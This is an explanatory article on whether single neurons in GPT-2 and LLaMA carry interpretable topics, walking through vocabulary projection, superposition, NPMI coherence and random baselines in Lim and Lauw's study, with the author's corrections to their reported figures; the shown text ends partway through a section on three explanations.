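# Interpretable concepts in neurons from GPT-2 to LLaMA: how results change with depth and model size

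## What does it mean to look for a concept in a single neuron?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, or parameters. Training sets these automatically, and nobody specifies what each one is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what the parts of such a network do, using its weights and the values it computes as it runs. One approach is to ask whether a single neuron, a very small part of the network, stands for something a person would recognise, such as food or units of measurement.

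Researchers have often looked for concepts in single neurons of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, start at 7 billion. Findings about GPT-2 neurons only partly apply to LLaMA. Some of the reasons have to do with the models and others with the methods used to study them, and telling these apart requires some basic concepts.

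### From token to neuron

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the first LLaMA models have about 32,000. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it back, producing a running total that interpretability researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each possible next token, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

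GPT-2 and LLaMA are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layer") works on each position separately. It expands each position's vector into a longer hidden layer and then shrinks it again. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and the MLP block's hidden layer has 3,072. Each coordinate of that hidden layer is a neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) states this definition explicitly. Some authors also call the coordinates of the residual stream neurons, but "residual dimensions" is a clearer name for them.

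The computation of one neuron is short. Let x be the vector that enters the MLP block, w the neuron's input weights, b a constant and v the neuron's output weights. Then:

activation: a = φ(w · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream: a × v

The product w · x is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w, so the input weights determine which inputs activate the neuron. The nonlinearity φ is a fixed function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps most negative values to nearly zero. The activation a is a single number that changes from token to token, while v stays the same for every text. The block's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions and a constant, so a researcher can study one neuron's contribution separately. LLaMA's neurons are gated, meaning that each has two sets of input weights and multiplies two values to get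 the activation, but their output side has the same form.

### Two ways of reading a neuron

The formula has an input side and an output side, and each gives a way to find out what a neuron is about.

On the input side, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the neuron's activation at every token, and looks at the passages where it was highest. Anything these passages have in common is a candidate for the neuron's concept. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives the example of a neuron that responds to phrases describing a period of time and ending in "a". The method needs a lot of computation, and the results depend on the texts, because a concept that never occurs in them cannot appear among the top passages.

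A neuron's output weights can be interpreted without running the model on any text. Vocabulary projection multiplies the output weights v by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting these numbers shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) explain why this ranking is informative in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If u is a token's unembedding vector and a is the neuron's activation, the neuron multiplies that token's probability by exp(a × (u · v)), before the model rescales all probabilities to sum to one. Since u · v is fixed, the activation only determines the strength of the effect and, if negative, reverses its direction. One neuron they examined in GPT-2 small has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and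 "sushi" near the top of its list, and another has "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

Vocabulary projection treats a neuron's contribution as if it went straight to the unembedding matrix, ignoring how later layers can react to it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) therefore presents the projection as an approximation of the neuron's effect on the final prediction. The approximation is close for a neuron in the last layer, but many more layers can react to the output of a neuron in the first.

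The two readings can also disagree when neither is wrong. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature, the paper's general term for a neuron or a direction in the model's vector space, that activates on sentences about business and financial competition and promotes tokens related to war. A person would label it "business" from the activating texts alone but "war" from the promoted tokens alone. Together, the two readings suggest that the feature detects a business setting and makes metaphors such as "trade war" and "bidding war" more likely to follow.

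Gur-Arieh and colleagues described 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct in two ways, from the texts that activate each neuron and from vocabulary projection. To test each description, they had a second language model write five sentences that should activate the neuron if the description was right and five that should not. A description passed if the first five sentences produced the higher average activation. Descriptions from activating texts passed for 85.6% of neurons, and those from vocabulary projection passed for 71.2%. Vocabulary projection did better in another test, in which the researchers forced the activation up and asked which description fitted the text the model then wrote. Activating texts are therefore better for describing what activates a neuron, while vocabulary projection is better for describing its effect on the output, and a neuron can pass as interpretable in one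 of these respects but fail in the other.

The same team compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features of another model, Gemma-2 2B, using only features where both descriptions had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, one was a more general version of the other, or the two described different aspects that made sense together. These features were directions that a separate network had extracted from the model, not single neurons, so the percentages are only a rough guide for neurons.

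### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron may have more than one concept even on one side. In *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, Lim and Lauw (2023) took the more than 500 words that neuron 245 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small promotes most and sorted them into topics, which are sets of ten words that tend to occur in the same documents. One topic is about trade ("wholesale", "price", "demand", "consumers"). Another is about appearance ("pale", "black", "thin", "dark"), and others contain words for streets and platforms, or for the rounds and trophies of a competition. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, as opposed to a monosemantic neuron, which would respond to only one concept. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, regard polysemantic neurons as the usual case.

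The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this use of the term. For example, a network can store three features, A, B and C, in two coordinates by representing each as an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The test for a feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. If A occurs alone, the test for A gives 1 and the tests for B and C give −0.5, which a nonlinearity can cut to zero, so A is recovered exactly. If B and C occur together, however, their tests each give only 0.5, because the two arrows partly cancel.

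The scheme therefore works well if features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are present in any one input. Much of what people write about is sparse, since few passages involve sushi, and even fewer involve both sushi and contract law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need a cleaner direction of their own. The example also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. If arrow A lies along the first coordinate, that coordinate changes whenever any of the three features is present.

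*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that finding polysemantic neurons does not prove superposition. Two coordinates have room for two features, but if training puts the feature directions at 45 degrees to the axes, each coordinate will still respond to both features. The architecture fixes the axes, and training does not necessarily align features with them.

In either case, we can't say what share of neurons is interpretable without specifying a test. *Toy Models of Superposition* asks whether neurons correspond cleanly to one feature, and suggests that this is rare in large language models. Neuron 245 fails that test. Lim and Lauw ask whether they can extract at least one coherent topic from the words a neuron promotes, and neuron 245 passes with several topics. It might also pass a test that looks only at the top activating passages, if one of its concepts produced much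 higher activations than the others. A sparse probe, a simple classifier that may use only a few neurons to detect a chosen concept, can give credit to neurons that each carry only part of that concept. A high percentage from one of these tests and a low percentage from another may therefore describe the same model, and a fall from one model to the next is meaningful only if the test stayed the same.

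### Why every test needs a random baseline

People easily find patterns in word lists, and so do algorithms that search for them. To measure how easily, Lim and Lauw replaced the tokens that a neuron promotes with randomly drawn tokens, 50,000 times, and ran the rest of their procedure unchanged. The random pools still gave an average of 5.77 topics each. A random pool contained about 559 words, which can form more than 10²⁰ different sets of ten, so some coherent sets are bound to exist. Lim and Lauw warn of a "false illusion of interpretability". Getting five or six topics from a neuron is therefore no evidence that it has any. The evidence has to come from a difference between real neurons and random pools, for instance in how coherent their topics are on a word co-occurrence score such as NPMI.

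Human judges need the same control. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students in language processing to mark any pattern shared by at least four of the 30 tokens that a neuron promotes most. For 120 neurons from GPT-2 small, 37% of the tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real output weights. Careful readers thus found patterns in noise at close to half the rate they did in real neurons. The relative gap was wider for patterns of meaning, as opposed to grammar, at 24.9% against 4%. The control used only ten random vectors, so its figures are rough.

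A baseline can also change how large a difference looks. In the sentence test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a description unrelated to its neuron should pass about half the time by chance. The scores of 85.6% and 71.2% are therefore about 36 and 21 points above chance, and the relative difference between those margins is considerably larger than between the raw scores.

The right random baseline depends on the claim being tested. Random tokens show what the scoring procedure produces without a model. Dravid and colleagues look for neurons with matching activations in independently trained models. When they ran their matching on untrained networks with random weights, they found few matches and no steady growth with size, which indicates that the growth in trained models comes from training. Comparisons between model families need a separate baseline for each family, because different tokenizers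 change which words a random pool can form. When Lim and Lauw adapted their procedure to LLaMA's tokens, the random average was 4.88 topics per pool instead of 5.77.

### Comparing models of different sizes

"Larger" can mean more parameters, more layers or more neurons, and these do not grow together. The dimensions below for the GPT-2 and first-generation LLaMA models come from Lim and Lauw. The last row follows from the published dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

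| Model | Parameters | Residual dimensions | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,600 | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 4,096 | 32 | 11,008 | 352,256 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 5,120 | 40 | 13,824 | 552,960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |

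LLaMA-7B has over four times the parameters of GPT-2 XL but only 15% more neurons. Most of the extra parameters are in the neurons' weights. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, or 3,200 in total. Each neuron in LLaMA-7B has two sets of input weights and one set of output weights, each 4,096 long, or 12,288 in total. GPT-2 XL has more than eight times as many neurons as GPT-2 small. If concepts compete for a limited supply of neurons, that supply increases much more within the GPT-2 family than between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-7B, so a difference between the latter two models needs an explanation other than the number of neurons.

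LLaMA-7B also has fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, so the same layer number does not mark the same point in both models. Researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the number of layers in its model. Layer 9 of GPT-2 small and layer 24 of LLaMA-7B both have a relative depth of 0.75, whereas layer 9 of LLaMA-7B has a relative depth of 0.28. This comparison assumes, for convenience, that a model with more layers spreads the same processing steps, in the same order, over those layers, which may not be true. Relative depth is also coarse for small models. One layer covers 8% of the depth of GPT-2 small but about 3% of the depth of LLaMA-7B, so counting layers from zero instead of one shifts a GPT-2 small result by the equivalent of two or three LLaMA-7B layers.

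## How many neurons in GPT-2 carry a recognisable topic?

Lim and Lauw applied one procedure to every MLP neuron in all four sizes of GPT-2, so the results can be compared by size within one model family. They examined only the output side of each neuron and counted it as topical if the words it promotes yield at least one topic, based on word statistics from Wikipedia. Most GPT-2 neurons pass this test, but so do nearly all random pools of words, so the coherence of the topics is more informative than the pass rate.

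### Neurons as topic models

A topic model is a statistical tool for sorting a large collection of documents by subject. It lists typical words for each topic and estimates how much of each topic every document contains. A neural topic model does this with a small neural network. Each neuron in the network's hidden layer represents one topic, and the neuron's output weights assign a score to every word in the vocabulary. The topic's word list consists of the highest-scoring words.

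A GPT-2 neuron's output weights also lead to a score for every token, so Lim and Lauw propose reading the neuron in the same way. Because of superposition, they expect one neuron's scores to mix several topics. They treat the scores as a sum of interpretable parts, one for each topic, plus a remainder with no interpretation, and try to separate the parts. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) builds on this idea and examines whether a language model's internal states also contain the mix of topics in each document, which is the other half of a topic model.

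### From one neuron to a pool of words

Lim and Lauw set one neuron to 1 and all others to 0, so that the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is its output weights. They then use two paths to turn this vector into logits, the token scores that the model converts to probabilities. The direct path is vocabulary projection. The complete path first passes the vector through all later layers, as if it were a token's residual stream. The two paths are identical for neurons in the last layer.

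They repeat the exercise for residual dimensions, setting one coordinate of the residual stream to 1 just before a given layer. The complete path runs through that layer and all later ones, while the short path goes from that layer straight to the output. GPT-2 small has 9,216 combinations of coordinate and layer, a quarter as many as it has MLP neurons.

Unlike vocabulary projection, the complete path includes the effects of later layers. But those layers normally receive the sum of thousands of contributions, and here they receive only one. Because the layers are nonlinear, they may process an isolated neuron's contribution differently than they would in a real sentence. GPT-2 also rescales the vector before each attention and MLP block, so even a weak input can produce updates of ordinary size, which may outweigh the neuron's own contribution.

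Lim and Lauw then sort GPT-2's tokens by their logits, taking the top 900 as the positive pool and the bottom 900 as the negative pool. Each pool contains less than 2% of the vocabulary, but thirty times as many tokens as Geva and colleagues showed to their human judges. The pool size is the same for every neuron, so if a neuron strongly promotes only 50 tokens, its positive pool will also contain 850 weaker ones.

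Many tokens are fragments, so the next step keeps only those that match one of the 40,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. About 31,000 GPT-2 tokens match, but to only about 19,000 different words, since GPT-2 has separate tokens for variants such as "market" and "Market". This leaves positive pools with between 326 and 511 words on average, depending on the model and the path.

The list leaves out stop words (function words such as "the"), so "topic" is narrower than "concept". The GPT-2 neuron that promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein" has an obvious pattern, but this filter would probably remove those words, and the neuron might then count as having no topic.

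### Measuring coherence with NPMI

To decide which words belong together, Lim and Lauw use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which the linguist Gerlof Bouma introduced in 2009. For two words w₁ and w₂:

NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂)) ] / (−log P(w₁, w₂))

Here P(w₁) is the share of text passages that contain w₁, and P(w₁, w₂) is the share that contain both words. The fraction in square brackets is the ratio of how often the words occur together to how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by −log P(w₁, w₂) keeps the score between −1 and 1.

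Suppose that two words each occur in 1% of passages. If they were independent, they would occur together in 0.01%. If they occur together in 0.1%, which is ten times as often, the score is log 10 divided by log 1,000, or 0.33. The score would be 0 if they occurred together in 0.01% of passages, and 1 if they always occurred together. The logarithm is undefined for words that never occur together, so Lim and Lauw add 10⁻¹² to the joint probability. This pair would then score −0.67 if its words never occurred together. The score of a ten-word topic is the average over its 45 pairs of words.

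NPMI is only useful here if it agrees with human judgement. Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*, tested this with 40 participants in eight groups. For each of their group's 100 ten-word lists, participants individually sorted the words into related clusters. The more they grouped a list's words together, the higher its NPMI on Wikipedia tended to be, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The neuron study quotes the correlation without the added constant, 0.66, although its own formula includes the constant.

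The choice of text matters more than the constant. When the word statistics came from scientific abstracts, the correlation fell to 0.30. With Wikipedia, it ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across groups of participants. Lim and Lauw (2024), in *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, found that participants' self-rated English proficiency affected the agreement. NPMI is therefore a reasonable measure for averages over thousands of neurons, but a single topic can score well and still look odd to a reader.

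### Splitting the pool into topics

The next step is to find the ten-word sets with the highest average NPMI. A pool of several hundred words has too many possible sets to check them all, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known exact method stays fast as pools grow. Lim and Lauw first divide the pool into small word sets with a shortcut they call the star heuristic, then solve the problem exactly within each one.

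A star consists of one central word and all words whose NPMI with it is at least 0.1. The algorithm ranks the stars by the average NPMI between centre and neighbours and starts with the highest. It keeps at most 23 neighbours, choosing those with the highest NPMI with the centre, so no word set exceeds 24 words. It then moves down the ranking, skipping stars whose centre is already in use and considering only unused neighbours. Word sets with fewer than ten words do not count.

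There are just under two million ways to choose ten words from a word set of 24, and a solver can find the best choice. If it does not finish within two or three minutes, Lim and Lauw accept the best answer so far. Each word set yields one topic, so no word can appear in two topics of the same pool, even if it has two meanings. The threshold of 0.1 applies only to pairs that include the central word, so the other pairs may be unrelated and the finished topic's average can fall below 0.1.

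Neuron 245 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, the earlier example of a polysemantic neuron, has 541 words in its positive pool on the complete path. The star heuristic found six word sets in this pool:

| Some of the topic's words | Average NPMI |
|---|---|
| wholesale, price, demand, consumers | 0.197 |
| pale, black, thin, dark | 0.187 |
| hall, ceiling, floor, kneeling | 0.106 |
| avenue, street, yard, platform | 0.103 |
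| round, draw, trophy, competition | 0.102 |
| hands, ball, grab, slip | 0.069 |

The word set about trade had 15 words, and the solver dropped "fair", "financial", "commercial", "trade" and "free". The last three word sets had exactly ten words each, so the solver kept them all. The street topic includes both the singular and the plural of "avenue", "line" and "platform", so it is less varied than it looks. Lim and Lauw assign the last topic to sport, but it could equally be about hands.

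The six word sets contain only 85 of the 541 words in the pool, leaving 456 (84%) in no set. A neuron can have several topics even when most of the words it promotes fit no topic, so the number of topics is not a measure of how much of the neuron's effect they cover.

### Results for the four sizes of GPT-2

The table gives Lim and Lauw's results for positive pools, averaged over all layers. They first removed topics that consist largely of very common words. "Best topic" is the average NPMI of the highest-scoring topic in each pool.

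| Starting point and path | Measure | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron, complete | Topics per pool | 6.76 | 4.89 | 8.26 | 10.88 |
| | Best topic | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.221 | 0.232 |
| | No topic, as printed | 7.5% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| MLP neuron, direct | Topics per pool | 9.76 | 10.84 | 8.37 | 9.12 |
| | Best topic | 0.218 | 0.232 | 0.188 | 0.199 |
| | No topic, as printed | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
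| Residual dimension, complete | Topics per pool | 5.68 | 5.45 | 7.76 | 9.62 |
| | Best topic | 0.215 | 0.209 | 0.226 | 0.227 |
| | No topic, as printed | 11.0% | 9.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Residual dimension, short | Topics per pool | 8.10 | 6.80 | 6.66 | 6.88 |
| | Best topic | 0.227 | 0.216 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| | No topic, as printed | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

For MLP neurons on the complete path, Lim and Lauw report that 7.5% have no topic in GPT-2 small and 3.1% in GPT-2 XL. These percentages need correcting, because their other figures imply that they are shares of all pools, positive and negative together. In GPT-2 small, they extracted 211,612 topics from positive pools, at an average of 6.76 per pool, so about 31,300 of these pools have a topic. The model has 36,864 positive pools, one for each neuron, so about 15% have no topic, which is twice the reported figure. The same calculation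 gives the same factor of two, within rounding, for every size and path, and two of their LLaMA tables differ by about that factor.

With this correction, about 85% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small and 94% of those in GPT-2 XL have at least one topic in their positive pool on the complete path. On the direct path, the shares are about 98% for small and 95% for XL.

Lim and Lauw observe that larger models seem to produce more topics per pool. XL does have more than small on the complete path, although medium has fewer than small. But on the direct path, XL has slightly fewer topics per MLP neuron than small, a less coherent best topic and more pools without any topic. XL has four times as many layers as small, so a vector on the complete path usually passes through many more layers in XL. The additional topics could come from those layers rather than from the neuron where the path starts.

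Another possible explanation for the rise in the best topic's score from 0.202 to 0.232 is that a pool of eleven topics has more chances to contain a very good one than a pool of seven. If topics in general became more coherent with model size, the average score over all topics should rise too, but for MLP neurons on the complete path it stays between 0.127 and 0.130 in all four models. XL's pools therefore contain more topics of about the same quality.

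The tokens that a GPT-2 neuron suppresses most, its negative pool, are far less likely to form a topic than those it promotes, and this changes little with model size. For MLP neurons on the complete path, negative pools average 2.08 topics in GPT-2 small and 2.98 in XL, counting only pools that have any. After the same correction, about 71% of negative pools in small and 68% in XL have no topic. The best topic's score falls from 0.216 to 0.160.

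### How far do the topics exceed chance?

Lim and Lauw report that 0.54% of their random pools had no topic in one table and that none did in another. Random tokens therefore pass the test more often than the neurons of GPT-2 small, partly because random pools contain more words from the Wikipedia list than real pools do. The number of topics does not reliably separate neurons from chance either, since random pools average 5.77 topics, compared with 4.89 for MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium on the complete path.

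Coherence gives a clearer result. The best topic in a positive pool averages between 0.188 and 0.232 across the four models and four paths. Lim and Lauw give two values for the random baseline, 0.145 in their main results table and 0.097 in the fuller appendix table, and do not explain the difference. The scores for small and XL are identical in both tables. Positive pools beat both baseline values, even though they offer fewer words to choose from. The choice of baseline matters more for negative pools, because a score of 0.160 is only slightly above 0.145.

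The apparent improvement with model size also depends on the baseline. For MLP neurons on the complete path, the best topic scores 0.057 above the higher baseline in GPT-2 small and 0.087 above it in XL, so the margin grows by about half. Above the lower baseline, the margin grows by less than a third, from 0.105 to 0.135.

Lim and Lauw do not report how many individual neurons have a topic that chance would rarely produce, for example one that scores higher than 95% of random pools. They report that the scores of real and random pools differ significantly, with p below 0.001, but with tens of thousands of pools even a small difference would reach that level. Their published means and spreads allow a rough estimate if we assume the scores are normally distributed. Among MLP neurons with a topic on the complete path, about 55% in GPT-2 small and 70% in XL would exceed the 95% threshold with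 the higher baseline, and about 82% and 89% with the lower one. Best-of-several scores are unlikely to be exactly normal, so these numbers indicate only the order of magnitude. Even so, the unexplained baseline affects the estimate more than the step from GPT-2 small to XL.

Lim and Lauw's baseline may be too weak because it draws tokens independently of one another. In a trained model, related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so even an arbitrary direction in the residual stream may promote related words together. A neuron could therefore beat random tokens even if it did no better than a random direction. A stricter control would replace the neuron's output weights with random ones and keep the rest of the model, as Geva and colleagues did for their human judges.

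*Deep de Finetti* (2023) trained classifiers to predict the mixture of topics in a document from a language model's internal representation of it. As a control, it included a GPT-2 with random weights, to separate what the model had learned from what the classifier could learn by itself. On a collection of newsgroup posts, classifiers did substantially better with the trained models than with the random one. This is good evidence that training gives GPT-2 information about topics. But the classifiers used whole representations, so the information could be spread over many dimensions without any single neuron having a topic.

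### Testing the topics on real text

The results so far come from GPT-2's weights alone. To test whether the topics relate to the texts the model processes, Lim and Lauw used GPT-2 as a topic model for existing document collections, without training it for the task. They reasoned that, if their interpretation of the model was correct, documents on a subject should often activate the parts of the model with topics on that subject.

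They ran GPT-2 on four collections, including 20NewsGroup, which has about 16,000 newsgroup posts, and M10, which has about 8,000 texts averaging six words each. For every token, they gave ten votes in each layer to the most active residual dimensions, and kept the dimensions that passed a threshold. In GPT-2 small, this left 21% of dimensions for 20NewsGroup and 32% for M10. They then extracted topics from these dimensions, using word statistics from the collection itself instead of Wikipedia. An algorithm picked the 20 topics with the highest NPMI on the collection while limiting how many words the topics shared.

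Lim and Lauw used three established topic models for comparison. ProdLDA and CTM are neural topic models trained on the collection, and BERTopic uses document embeddings from a separate language model. Lim and Lauw also applied their selection algorithm to topics from ProdLDA and CTM, which makes the comparison fairer. The ranges for GPT-2 cover all four sizes and both residual paths.

| Method | 20NewsGroup: NPMI on collection | 20NewsGroup: NPMI on Wikipedia | M10: NPMI on collection | M10: NPMI on Wikipedia |
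|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProdLDA | −0.059 | 0.045 | −0.028 | 0.007 |
| CTM | −0.060 | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.050 |
| BERTopic | −0.002 | 0.069 | −0.049 | 0.023 |
| ProdLDA, selected topics | 0.085 | 0.075 | −0.023 | 0.014 |
| CTM, selected topics | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| GPT-2 | 0.164 to 0.197 | 0.112 to 0.140 | 0.135 to 0.180 | 0.021 to 0.045 |

GPT-2's topics have the highest NPMI on both collections, but the algorithm selected them for high NPMI. It also had many candidates, since the votes left about 1,900 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 11,800 in XL for 20NewsGroup, and a dimension can have several topics. The Wikipedia scores are more independent evidence because the algorithm did not use them in the final selection. On those scores, GPT-2 does clearly better than the other methods for 20NewsGroup, while CTM does better for M10.

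Lim and Lauw conclude that their interpretations of individual neurons are likely to be meaningful. The check shows that the dimensions GPT-2 uses most on a collection can supply coherent topics that fit the collection. However, it has no control that runs the same selection on random pools or on dimensions the collection rarely activates, so it is hard to tell how much of the fit comes from the dimensions and how much from choosing the best 20 topics out of many. The check also covers only residual dimensions, so it does not directly support the topics of MLP neurons.

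## What happens when the same test is run on LLaMA?

Lim and Lauw also applied their procedure to every layer of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. Neurons in both models yield topics, but these are much closer to chance than GPT-2's. The best topics clearly beat random pools only when the neuron's output passes through all later layers, and even then the margin is small. Lim and Lauw had to change the procedure in several ways to handle LLaMA's tokens, so the measurement may explain part of the difference between the two model families.

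### Rebuilding words from fragments

LLaMA's vocabulary is smaller than GPT-2's and consists largely of word fragments, so few of its tokens directly match a word on the Wikipedia list. Lim and Lauw therefore lowercase each word on the list, split it into a set of fragments with LLaMA's tokenizer, and count it as part of a neuron's pool if the pool contains all of those fragments. This method can match about 36,000 words, compared with 19,000 for GPT-2.

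The rule can credit a neuron with words it does not promote. If a pool contains the fragments "master" and "ing", "mastering" counts, even if "ing" is there only because the neuron promotes verb endings in general. In real text, the model would produce the two fragments one after the other, but the pool describes a single position. One pool from LLaMA-13B contains "eps", "ips" and "lps", and "jane", "kane" and "lane". These words share letters but not a subject, which suggests that they were included because of shared fragments.

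A few common fragments can produce a very large number of words. To limit this, Lim and Lauw start with 900 tokens, as for GPT-2, and remove 50 at a time until the pool forms fewer than 900 words. LLaMA's pools therefore vary in how many tokens they contain, unlike GPT-2's.

Lim and Lauw also lowered the minimum NPMI a word must have with the central word to join its set, from 0.1 to 0.025. For two words that each occur in 1% of passages, a score of 0.1 means they occur together 2.3 times as often as chance would predict, and a score of 0.025 means 1.25 times as often. The lower threshold allows weaker word sets, which increases the number of topics and reduces their average coherence. For positive pools, Lim and Lauw also raised the maximum size of a word set from 24 to 32 words. The solver can then choose ten words in more than 64 million ways, up from about two million.

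### Results for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B

The table shows the results for MLP neurons, after Lim and Lauw removed topics made up mostly of very common words. "Average topic" is the mean NPMI of all topics. The word counts come from randomly selected layers.

| Model and path | Pool | Words per pool | Topics per pool | Best topic | Average topic | No topic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, complete | Positive | 609 | 6.98 | 0.128 | 0.031 | 15% |
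| | Negative | 40 | 3.07 | 0.102 | 0.060 | 86% |
| 7B, direct | Positive | 144 | 3.60 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 15% |
| | Negative | 144 | 3.63 | 0.103 | 0.050 | 15% |
| 13B, complete | Positive | 311 | 7.35 | 0.122 | 0.039 | 1% |
| | Negative | 101 | 2.18 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 48% |
| 13B, direct | Positive | 162 | 3.97 | 0.094 | 0.037 | 2% |
| | Negative | 162 | 4.00 | 0.094 | 0.038 | 2% |
| Random pools | | 174 | 4.88 | 0.099 | 0.038 | 0% |

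On the complete path, the best topic in a positive pool averages 0.128 in LLaMA-7B and 0.122 in LLaMA-13B, compared with 0.099 in random pools. These margins of 0.029 and 0.023 are at least two thirds smaller than the margin in GPT-2 XL, which was 0.087 or 0.135, depending on which of the two published baselines is right. Residual dimensions give almost the same averages, 0.130 for 7B and 0.122 for 13B.

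Positive pools show no such advantage in the average over all topics, which is 0.031 in LLaMA-7B and 0.039 in LLaMA-13B, against 0.038 for random pools. In GPT-2, positive pools beat both baselines on this measure too.

On the direct path, the best topics score within 0.005 of random pools. Lim and Lauw conclude that topics can be inferred only from positive pools on the complete path. The LLaMA-13B figures support this, but the LLaMA-7B result is less clear because its average topic on the direct path scores 0.050, somewhat above chance. But that average excludes the 15% of pools with no topic, whereas every random pool has at least one, so the comparison slightly favours the real neurons.

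As with GPT-2 XL, the topics may come from the later layers. This doubt is therefore stronger for LLaMA, because in GPT-2 the direct path also beat chance.

On the direct path, GPT-2's positive pools contain far more topics than its negative pools, whereas LLaMA's two kinds of pool are almost identical. Gating may be the reason, because a gated neuron can easily have a negative activation, which makes it promote the tokens in its negative pool.

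The last column includes the same correction as the GPT-2 results. For positive pools in LLaMA-7B on the complete path, the correction raises the published 7.4% to about 15%, the same share as in GPT-2 small. Even the corrected shares can't be safely compared between the two model families, because LLaMA's pools had to pass a much lower threshold.

### How much of the excess comes from larger pools?

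As in GPT-2, a pool with more topics is more likely to contain a very good one. LLaMA's positive pools on the complete path have about seven topics each, while random pools have 4.9, so some of LLaMA's advantage could come from the number of topics alone.

Lim and Lauw do not estimate this effect, but their averages allow a rough calculation. In random pools, topic scores average 0.038 and the best of about five averages 0.099. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.053, and the best of seven would average about 0.11. On this estimate, the larger number of topics accounts for roughly 40% of the excess in LLaMA-7B and half of it in LLaMA-13B. The true shares could be quite different, because the algorithm starts with the most promising word sets and so topics from one pool are not independent.

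The real pools have more topics because they contain more words, which is partly a result of how Lim and Lauw rebuild words from tokens. A random pool of 900 tokens has a 2.8% chance of containing any particular token but only a 0.08% chance of containing any particular pair, so it yields mostly single-token words. A real pool with many common fragments can produce many related words, such as "function", "functions", "functioning", "functionally" and "functionality", which all occur in one pool from LLaMA-13B. A fairer baseline would match the number of words in each pool as well as the number of tokens.

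That LLaMA-13B pool belongs to neuron 206 in layer 3 and has seven topics. The best, with an NPMI of 0.115, is about cell biology ("dna", "rna", "acid", "stem"). Another contains words for websites. The last two score below zero, meaning their words occur together less often than expected by chance. Lim and Lauw's best guesses for these are "horror trope" and "British military", but they also say that some of the topics seem incoherent.

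Averages can also hide differences between neurons. The best-topic scores on the complete path have a standard deviation of 0.08 in LLaMA-7B and 0.05 in LLaMA-13B, compared with 0.03 for random pools. If the scores were normally distributed, about 40% of LLaMA-7B's neurons with a topic and 30% of LLaMA-13B's would beat 95% of random pools. The same estimate gave 55% for GPT-2 small and 70% for XL with the higher of the two baselines. Even on the direct path, it gives about 18% for LLaMA-7B and 14% for LLaMA-13B, compared with 5% expected by chance. Differences in pool size probably account for some of this spread, but a minority of LLaMA's neurons may well have coherent topics even though the average neuron looks random.

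### Lim and Lauw's three explanations

Lim and Lauw suggest three reasons why LLaMA's neurons look less topical than GPT-2's. They do not test these reasons separately, but their results and later work provide some evidence for or against each.

A larger model may spread each concept over more neurons, leaving less of it in any one neuron, which Lim and Lauw call "topical sparsity". The GPT-2 results suggest that the number of neurons isn't the cause. That number grows far more from GPT-2 small to XL than from XL to LLaMA-7B, yet from small to XL the best topic improves on the complete path and declines only modestly on the direct path. LLaMA-13B has 57% more neurons than LLaMA-7B, and its best topic is slightly weaker while its average topic is slightly better. A model could still spread its concepts more thinly for another reason, such as a different training process or activation function.

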